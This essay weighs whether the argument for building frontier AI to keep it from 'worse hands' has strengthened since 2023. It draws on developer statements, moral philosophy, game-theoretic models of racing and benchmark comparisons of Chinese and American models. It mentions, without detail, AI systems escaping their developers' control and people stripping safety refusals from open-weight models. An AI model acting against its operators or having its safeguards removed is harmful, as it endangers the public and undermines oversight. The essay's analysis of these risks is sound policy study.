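# Whether the case for keeping frontier AI out of "worse hands" has strengthened or weakened since 2023

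## The argument and how it stood in 2023

The worse-hands argument is the claim that a developer may, or should, build frontier AI because otherwise a less careful or more dangerous actor will have it first. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many of them. Some of these companies believe the technology could end in disaster. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that competitive races might push companies or countries into deploying untrustworthy ones, with possibly catastrophic results. At the time, Anthropic was starting to offer its own model, Claude, to customers. The worse-hands argument connects the belief that the technology is dangerous with the decision to build it.

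A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training process adjusts until the model answers questions or writes code well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Many leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, including by removing the refusals its makers trained into it.

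Training and running a model takes compute, the stock of advanced chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of AI, because models have improved predictably as developers used more of it. American companies design the most capable chips, and US export controls limit their sale to China. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can partly make up for a shortage of chips. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which reproduces much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

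### The argument in the developers' own words

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Musk replied the same evening that this was probably worth a conversation, and by December they had founded OpenAI with several others. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the messages, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

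The "worse hands" that first worried OpenAI's founders were Google's. They feared one company's monopoly over a decisive technology. In February 2016 Musk wrote that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders' remedy was to spread the technology around. Greg Brockman, another founder, reasoned that many AI agents of about the same capability could keep any one bad actor in check. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, had already seen a problem with this. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, publishing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind, so the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk's and Sutskever's messages are both in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the court exhibits.

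In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman used the argument against Musk, a fellow founder. They told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work). They shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one, but they also thought that the control Musk was demanding over OpenAI would let Musk create one.

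Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, made a more modest version of the argument in March 2023. Its *Core views* reasoned that a laboratory that cared about safety had to work with large models, because the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level and several safety techniques worked only on large models. Too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier". This argument requires a laboratory to be near the frontier, but not first. The essay named no country. It granted that progress spread over centuries might be preferable, but said that the company had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated. It also allowed for a pessimistic case in which safety proves nearly unsolvable and Anthropic's task would be to warn others and help halt development.

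China moved to the centre of the public debate that spring. After a group of technology leaders called for a six-month AI pause, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed it "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In May, Altman warned a Senate hearing that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Eight years earlier he had promised Musk that the laboratory that became OpenAI would aggressively support all regulation, and in 2023 he and other industry leaders were still asking Congress for some regulation.

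In July 2024, Altman argued in the Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian states would use AI to cement their power. "There is no third option", he wrote, in a passage that *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes at length. He called the American lead "far from guaranteed" and wanted stronger protection against the theft of model weights, many more data centres and power plants, and a clear policy on chip exports. *The Future of AI* (Losey, 2024) reprints longer extracts, including his suggestions for an international body, one of which was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

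Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most elaborate case that year in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give its owner a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War, and he thought a lead of one to three years could be enough for this. The lead would also give the United States time to work on safety. If it were two years ahead, it could delay by six months during the most dangerous phase to check that it could control its systems, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". He thought an early treaty "fanciful" and wanted to offer China a deal only once it was clear that the US would win.

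Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, shares much of this structure. It describes one future in which democracies lead by 12 to 24 months and another in which Chinese developers are roughly level. It argues that a narrow lead would push companies on both sides to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It asks Washington to close gaps in export controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. These measures would slow China or spread American products faster, but none addresses how fast American companies build. In 2016, OpenAI's founders wanted to disperse AI so that nobody could dominate, whereas Altman in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026 wanted a secure lead for one group of countries.

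### Three kinds of worse hands

"Worse hands" has meant different people in these texts, and the argument works differently for each.

In Altman's email and Anthropic's 2023 essay, the rival is a less careful company, which may also be in California. The main fear is loss of control, meaning harm done by a model that acts against the intentions of those who run it, although OpenAI's founders worried as much about who would own the resulting AI. A careful developer could reduce the danger by overtaking the careless one, by finding safety methods that the careless one adopts, or by supporting rules that bind both.

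The fear about authoritarian governments is that they would misuse AI for repression and war. Anthropic argues that rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and that powerful AI may remove this dependence. Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic police force would end coups and popular rebellions, so a dictator could stay in power indefinitely. The comparison here is between political systems, so which country develops powerful AI first, and by how much, matters much more than a particular company's safety culture.

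Criminals and terrorists do not train frontier models, so they would have to steal the weights, download an open-weight model or misuse a service. Aschenbrenner feared that bioweapons would become cheap enough for terrorist groups, and that North Korea or Iran could steal AI weights from American laboratories. Anthropic complains that once someone has removed the safeguards from Chinese open-weight models, they are available to "any state or non-state actor". A lead does little against this danger by itself, because the first developer to build a dangerous model also creates the first copy that anyone could steal. It protects people only if the leader can keep its weights secure and uses the time to build defences.

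Advocates often move between the three. Within a few pages, *2028* cites Chinese state repression, weak testing at Chinese companies and the spread of open weights, as if one lead would address all three. Good laws on corporate safety would weaken the case based on careless companies but not the case about Beijing.

### The five premises

Whichever rival it names, the argument needs five premises. "We" is the developer making it.

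1. Someone will build frontier AI whatever we do.
2. A rival is close enough to get there first.
3. The rival's hands are worse than ours.
4. Our being at the front prevents or reduces the harm.
5. The risk we add is smaller than the risk we avert.

Premise 1 is easiest to defend for a single company. If Anthropic had stayed out of the market in 2023, OpenAI and Google would have carried on. The premise is much less obvious for all the leading companies together, or for the US government, whose choices could change how fast anyone builds frontier AI. Each developer may be right that its own restraint would achieve little, even where joint restraint would achieve a lot.

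Premise 2 concerns how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. A close rival makes it more urgent to stay ahead, but it also leaves less time for safety work, and having that time was one of the main reasons for wanting a lead. If the nearest rival is far behind, the leader can slow down and has less justification for hurrying.

Premise 3 compares the speaker with a rival, so it depends on how both behave. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2018 Charter, which promised to assist, rather than compete with, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did.

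The developers have defended premise 4 in several ways. In 2023, Anthropic relied on safety research that only large models make possible. By 2026 it was stressing the power to shape the rules and norms of a new technology. Aschenbrenner relied on military superiority followed by a bargain. Safety research requires access to strong models, while Aschenbrenner's bargain requires a lead so large that the other side gives up hope of winning.

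Premise 5 has to account for the risks that a developer at the front adds. Its own model could escape control or be stolen. It may also spur rivals to hurry, and they can distil its models through its products. Anthropic recognised part of this in 2023 when it wrote that safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until the public state of the art had come closer to it. It called the trade-off a balancing act but did not quantify either side.

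The argument can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the worse actor gets the technology first if the developer stays out, and *q* the probability if the developer builds. Let *D* be the extra harm that the technology does in worse hands, and *R* the risk that the developer adds by building. The argument holds when (*p* − *q*) × *D* is greater than *R*. Premises 1 and 2 imply that *p* is high, premise 3 that *D* is more than zero, and premise 4 that *q* is lower than *p*. Premise 5 is the inequality itself. Safety research that helps everybody, whoever is first, adds to the left side. Even a very bad rival is not enough to make the argument hold if it is too far behind to get the technology first, because *p* is then small.

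### What observers believed in 2023

The best-known attempt in 2023 to calm fears about China was *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June article in Foreign Affairs by Toner, Xiao and Ding, three researchers who study AI and China. They argued that China's large language models (the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) were "at least two or three years behind" American ones. The estimate was an informed impression from Chinese AI researchers they had spoken to, and was not based on a common test of Chinese and American models.

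The supporting evidence was more concrete. WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, won admiring headlines for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations, and early users found that it struggled with basic mathematics. Of the Chinese models whose chips the three could identify, 17 ran on hardware from the American company Nvidia and three on Chinese-made chips. Censorship also held developers back, because a chatbot that says whatever the user's question suggests is a liability in China.

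They also compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, because it depended on research published abroad. If progress slowed elsewhere, China's would probably slow too. This bears directly on premise 2, because a pause in America might not give China the time it needed to catch up. They concluded that Congress could regulate from a position of strength, and compared the alarm about China to the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", both of which turned out to be fictional.

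People in industry saw things differently. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in April 2023 that the gap between the leaders was almost always "measured in months, not years". According to ThePrint, which relayed his interview with Nikkei Asia, he named three organisations at the absolute forefront: OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy, whose WuDao 2.0 Toner and her co-authors thought overrated. A month later Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, called the American position "relatively precarious". Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and Wang's business was AI, so both men had reason to dislike rules that might slow the industry. They could still have been right, but Smith gave no measurement to support his estimate, and the specific evidence from that spring points to a longer gap. On what was known at the time, premise 2 was weak for China. It was much stronger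 for competition between American companies, and Anthropic's case in *Core views* had rested on competition in general.

Observers disagreed about premise 3 too. In May 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, carried a commentary warning that Beijing's haste had "invited disaster" before and might do so again with AI (CNAS 2023). Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed out that Chinese developers already worked under stricter rules than American developers did. Both can be true, since many of the Chinese rules restricted what a chatbot could say about politics, which has little to do with keeping a dangerous system under control.

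American developers set the standard for open-weight models in 2023. Meta released Llama 2 that July, and Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. Safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards or a halt, barely existed. Anthropic promised one in March and published it in September, and OpenAI followed with a first version in December. China had had binding rules on AI-generated content since January, the European Union was close to passing its AI Act, and the United States had voluntary guidance but no comparable statute.

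## What would strengthen the argument, and what would defeat it

Developers and politicians draw three conclusions from the worse-hands argument. The most modest is that a careful developer should take part at the frontier, and Anthropic claimed little more than this in its 2023 essay. A bolder one is that the developer, or its country, should develop AI as fast as possible. The boldest is that it should refuse limits on its work, including any it might set for itself.

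*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against developing AI at full speed. It defines an actor as racing when the wish to reach AGI first drives most of what that actor does about AI. Such an actor has reason to avoid anything that slows its own work, and to slow its competitors. Full speed in this sense comes close to refusing limits, but a developer could also work as fast as the law allows while supporting a stricter law that binds everyone. Those who refuse limits go further. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. OpenAI cited the race with China when it opposed particular rules, such as those on copyrighted material.

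If, as Anthropic has argued, researchers can learn to control strong AI only by studying strong AI, then a safety-minded laboratory has a good reason to own such models and to be at the frontier. But the same premise weakens the case for developing them at full speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. They will therefore know less about safety when they reach any given level.

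Refusing limits is even less consistent with the case for taking part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI stays safe as long as its capability remains within the range its developer knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model has left that range. The tests are of little use to a developer that will not stop when a model fails them. Careless rivals give a careful developer a reason to take part, but they also give it a reason to want rules that bind those rivals.

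### A reason that can expire

Advocates of full speed like to invoke the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined it because he feared a German bomb and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using one. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985; a long excerpt is reprinted by the US National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*), he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Other scientists who had joined because of Germany stayed, some to see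 whether the calculations were right, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, *Retrospective*, describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once the German failure was clear. In an interview quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), Rotblat said he had realised on arrival how unlikely a German bomb was, but could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut.

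Rotblat's justification depended on a specific fear, that Germany would build the bomb first, so he could tell when it no longer applied. He kept working for most of a year while he was unsure about the German project, which is defensible, but he left after learning that Germany had abandoned it. Groves saw the Soviet Union as the rival, so the end of the German threat gave him no reason to stop.

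His departure did not stop the bomb either. Someone who cares only about outcomes might conclude that he achieved nothing by leaving, and that a scientist who stayed did nothing wrong, because others would have finished the work anyway. People who build frontier AI often make the same argument about their own work.

### "If I don't, someone will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He noted that most people are reluctant to take it seriously, but that it is very hard to dispute if moral decisions should depend only on their consequences. Glover accepted that view of morality, and thought an act that truly makes no difference to the outcome is not wrong. But he also thought people claim to make no difference far more often than they are entitled to, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College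 course notes on his paper.

In one of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits raid a village where each person's lunch is a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers lose their lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit did as much harm as if he had stolen a whole lunch. A company that brings dangerous AI forward by a few weeks may likewise do harm that nobody can trace to it, and still be responsible for its share. Glover also described spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference changes what other people do next. A new laboratory can start one if its rivals respond by spending more and testing less.

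Bernard Williams made the best-known objection to the excuse in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), with the case of George, an unemployed chemist with small children, poor health and an overworked wife. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the job will go to someone without scruples who would probably pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they bring about, would tell George to accept and think the answer obvious.

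Williams objected that this leaves out the common idea that people are responsible for their own acts in a way that they are not responsible for anyone else's. If George refuses and the other man develops worse weapons, that is the other man's act. Williams wrote that most people who say someone else leaves them "no alternative" are lying. On this view, a developer that builds a dangerous system cannot pass its responsibility on to China.

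The reply is that this puts George's clean conscience ahead of the people the weapons might kill, who would be safer with a reluctant chemist. Williams answered that this charge of squeamishness has force only for someone who already sees the matter as a utilitarian does. That answer seems too quick for AI. A laboratory director who could reduce the chance of a catastrophe for millions of people, and declined in order to stay uninvolved, would owe them an explanation. But the reply works only if the replacement would do more harm, so the dispute depends on facts about the rivals.

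George's situation also differs from a developer's. His job exists whether or not he takes it, whereas a new AI company adds a competitor. Williams admitted that his example rules out other options, but a company at the frontier has many, such as lobbying for rules or agreeing on a pace with its rivals. Most important, the older chemist wants George because George would push the work less hard. If George took the job and then worked as fast as the zealot, he would have no excuse. The example therefore supports taking part in the work but counts against doing it at full speed.

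*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises another difficulty when it discusses companies that might mistreat digital minds because their competitors would. If every company reasons this way, together they create the competition that each cites as its excuse, so the industry as a whole cannot claim that the race was imposed on it.

### Comparing the harms

The inequality in the previous section compared building with staying out. Choosing how fast to build requires another comparison, in which the letters have new meanings. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is first if the developer goes at full speed, and *q* the chance that the rival is first if the developer slows down. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. Let *D* be the expected harm if the developer is first at full speed, *d* if the developer is first after slowing, and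 *R* if the rival is first.

At full speed the developer is first with probability 1 − *p*, so the total expected harm is (1 − *p*)*D* + *pR*. After slowing it is (1 − *q*)*d* + *qR*. Slowing is better when

(1 − *q*)*d* + *qR* < (1 − *p*)*D* + *pR*.

As an illustration, suppose *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *D* = 20 and *R* = 40, with harm measured in any unit. At full speed, total expected harm is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22. If slowing halves the developer's own expected harm, so that *d* = 10, the total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16, and slowing is clearly better. If slowing only reduces the developer's own expected harm to *d* = 18, the total is 14.4 + 8 = 22.4, and full speed is slightly better. The break-even point is *d* = 17.5, so in this example a slowdown that doubles the rival's chance of winning is worthwhile if it removes more than an eighth of the developer's own expected harm.

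The same condition can take a form that is easier to interpret. Slowing is better when

(1 − *q*)(*D* − *d*) > (*q* − *p*)(*R* − *D*).

The left side is the benefit of delay if the developer still comes first, and the right side is the loss if the delay lets the rival overtake. Someone who favours racing must believe either that delay would make the developer's AI hardly any safer, or that it would make the rival much more likely to win and that a rival's victory would be much worse.

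Whether delay makes AI safer depends on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of slowing AI down, treats safety research as a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model. If that research is productive, a short delay makes later models much safer. A developer that slowed its releases but moved its safety staff to other work would have a *d* close to *D*.

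Much also depends on how bad people think losing would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They compared this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the example where slowing halves the developer's own harm, *R* would have to reach 100, five times *D*, before full speed was as good as slowing. But an official who treats defeat as infinitely bad will race regardless of the other figures if slowing makes defeat even slightly more likely.

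The formula also treats the rival's chances and behaviour as fixed, which they probably are not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were lagging in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If real developers behave like this, a leader that pulls away may make its rival more careless, which raises *R*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, so full speed may raise *p*. And if Chinese companies advance by building on American work, as Toner, Xiao and Ding thought, *q* would stay close to *p*. All three effects favour slowing. On the other side, powerful AI might cure diseases and speed up growth, and the loss from delaying those benefits, if counted, belongs in *d*.

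### Five triggers

A trigger is a change in the facts that, given the argument's premises, would require a developer to slow down. The comparison yields five triggers. The table starts from the case in which full speed is narrowly the better choice, then makes one change at a time. Its figures, too, are only illustrative.

| What changes | New figures | Harm if slowing | Harm at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
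| Nothing (starting case) | *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *D* = 20, *d* = 18, *R* = 40 | 22.4 | 22 |
| The rival is far behind | *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.05 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| Nothing can be kept from anyone | *D* = 35, *d* = 33 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| The rival's hands are no worse | *R* = 20 | 18.4 | 20 |
| Another means does the same work | *q* = 0.1 | 20.2 | 22 |
| The developer's own risk has grown | *D* = 30 | 22.4 | 31 |

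If the rival is far behind, it is unlikely to win whether or not the leader slows down, so even a modest gain in safety justifies the delay. Rotblat acted on this condition when he left the Manhattan Project.

If a developer cannot keep its model from others, coming first does not prevent what it feared. Rivals and criminals can steal the weights, distil the model or download an equivalent soon afterwards. Much of the harm in *R* then happens even when the developer wins, so *D* and *d* both rise towards *R*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies cannot currently prevent theft by a determined state. They report that observers generally place the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Restraint still has a point even if everything leaks, because a leader that slows down also delays the moment when others can copy its most dangerous model.

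If the fear is loss of control, a rival that tests its models as thoroughly as the developer does, and can stop as readily, is no worse than the developer. *R* then falls to *D*, and the developer has nothing to gain by overtaking that rival. Learning that a rival meets this standard would not remove the fear of misuse by an authoritarian government.

An agreement that made the rival slow down too, for example, would achieve the same result by another means. In the table this returns *q* to 0.1, and the developer gets the safety without the extra chance of losing. Anthropic has written that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, as CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to show what an agreement could be worth. If neither side races, each gets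 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. People who favour racing would give each side 2 points if both race, but the two philosophers lower this to 1 because a race increases the danger of catastrophe. Racing is still better against a rival who is certain to race, since 1 is more than 0, although they doubt that any rival is certain to. But the lower score raises the gain from an agreement from one point each to two.

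The last trigger, growth in the developer's own risk, does not always change the comparison. In the table, *D* rises while *d* and *R* stay the same, which fits a new danger that extra time would remove and that the rival would not share. If the danger of losing control grows by the same amount for everyone, at any speed, then *D*, *d* and *R* all rise together and the comparison does not change. So a developer can consistently say that AI has become much more dangerous and that it should keep racing, if it also believes delay would not help.

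Economists disagree about how rivals would react to such a shared danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who decide when to deploy AGI, where the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would ruin both. Each player suffers the disaster whether or not it caused it, so the size of the disaster does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting. A larger disaster only widens the range of conditions in which both players rush despite an expected loss.

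*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to maximum speed, while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm gains by abandoning. If the danger is low, both firms race in equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. In pacing, the leading firm goes a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At high levels, only pacing remains an equilibrium.

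The models differ in what happens to the loser. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the firm that is behind still earns profits, and each firm can see and respond to what the other does. In Tan's, whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Competition between American companies looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, so growing danger should make restraint easier for them. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the US and China as well. Many advocates of racing would deny this, because they expect AGI to let the winner dominate the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would allow that. Very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent with only today's systems but still give no decisive advantage over one slightly behind. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models from each other.

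### When the sum favours racing

Suppose the comparison slightly favors full speed, at 22 against 22.4 for slowing. Many people would still hesitate to call racing permissible, because the developer would endanger other people without asking them. In its discussion of digital minds, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* notes that people rightly set very high bars for harming some individuals to possibly benefit others, and that history is full of atrocities committed for some supposed greater good.

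Williams's other famous case helps show when such a duty might give way. Jim, a traveller, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thought that accepting might still be right, but not obviously so. Nobody exposed to the risks of frontier AI has begged the developers to build it, and the developers, unlike Jim, stand to make a great deal of money.

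The best defence of racing is that people already face the danger from the rival. If the developer's work lowers the total risk to each of them, they would have reason to accept it, and it is hard to see whom the developer has wronged. This defence has force when the reduction is large and reaches everyone. It is weaker when the benefit goes mainly to one country, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the case for racing is usually about national self-interest. A moral case would have to show that the developer's victory was much better for the world. The defence is weaker still when all the figures are estimates by the party that gains from racing. The duty not to endanger others does not forbid racing in every case, but it requires a clear margin and evidence that outsiders can check, so an advantage of 0.4 on guessed figures would not be enough.

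### Whether anything could count against the argument

A sceptic might say these triggers are irrelevant because people who make the argument never treat any fact as a reason to slow down. They say America must hurry to stay ahead if China is close, and must not waste its lead if China is far behind.

Anthropic's recent statements offer some support for the charge. Its *2028* paper describes America and its allies as competing "from a position of great strength", and Anthropic asks them to avoid "squandering" the advantage. The same paper says that Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company to a Senate committee in December 2025, criticised the previous administration for not acting decisively enough to "maintain and extend" the American lead.

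But the two claims are consistent, because the commanding lead is in chips and the narrow lead is in models. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic attributes the narrowness of the lead in models to smuggled chips, access to American compute abroad and distillation. Anthropic's conclusion is also about slowing China down, which lowers *p* and *q* and makes it safer for American companies to take their time.

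The charge is much more damaging to the case for full speed. Hurrying matters most when the rival is close enough for a slowdown to use up the lead. It matters little when the rival is years behind or so far ahead that it will win anyway. Anyone who recommends full speed regardless of the rival's position must have some other reason, such as profit or a belief that AI's benefits are urgent.

Proponents can also keep the argument from being refuted by changing the rival. OpenAI's founders were first concerned about Google, and by 2024 Altman was writing about authoritarian governments. Such a change can be honest, since a new danger can be real. But China differs from Google in how close a competitor it is, how careful it is and what it would do with AI, so each new rival requires new estimates of *p*, *q* and *R*.

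Advocates can fairly answer that nobody knows exactly how far behind a secretive rival is, and that it could close the gap suddenly, perhaps by stealing a model. Rotblat had the same worry about a German shortcut to the bomb. This is a good reason to want a margin for error, but not an unlimited one, and no developer has yet said how large a lead would be enough.

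## How far behind Chinese developers are

In 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that Chinese language models were two or three years behind, relying on conversations with Chinese researchers. Several organisations now give Chinese and American models the same tests, and most of their estimates for 2025 and 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind. News reports from the same period varied more, with some saying the American lead had disappeared and others putting it at up to nine months.

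### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, released a general-purpose model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such models only four months before R1. Investors were alarmed, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk.

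R1 came close to the best American models but did not quite match them. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, DeepSeek's own paper reported 79.8 per cent for R1 and 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests, gives a broader comparison. R1 scored 139.3 on it. A slightly later edition gives 136.6 for o1-mini, from September 2024, and 142.7 for the full o1, from December 2024. So R1 scored above an American model released four months earlier and below one released a month earlier. Any estimate of the gap in months is a little imprecise because new models are released only at intervals.

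The famous "$6 million" was the cost of one training run for V3, the model on which DeepSeek then built R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, which came to $5.6 million. The report said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips, so comparing it with an American company's whole budget was a mistake. But the run was economical. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about a tenth as much computation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

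Opinions differ on R1's practical value. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that two Chinese models from summer 2026 could do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If this is right, the advance from R1 to those models mattered more than the advance to R1, which alarmed investors.

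### Counting the gap in months

Epoch AI's index adjusts statistically for how hard each test is. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The lag is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. On this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

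The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It runs its tests itself, and some of them are private. Its method comes from the design of school examinations, with AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

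*p* = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so an easy task that everybody solves says little about who is better.

CAISI (2026) applied this method to 35 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. The evaluation gave equal weight to cyber skills (finding and exploiting weaknesses in software), software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then two months old. CAISI found that V4 performed like GPT-5, then eight months old.

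The two estimates came from different tests. On three sets of mathematics problems, V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest public model, between 96 and 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78. On a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps off the internet, V4 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 79. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which tests to report.

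CAISI is not neutral. It evaluates Chinese models in response to a White House plan, and its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models said that its parent institute wants to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that its chart shows a widening gap while an independent index showed a roughly constant one. This is a reason for caution about the trend, but CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is close to Epoch AI's average of seven.

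### The models of summer 2026

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's latest public Opus models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On PortBench, a coding test that Z.ai could not have trained it for, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent against 61 for Opus 4.8, so Z.ai's claim did not hold up there. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent unless it used a prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose.

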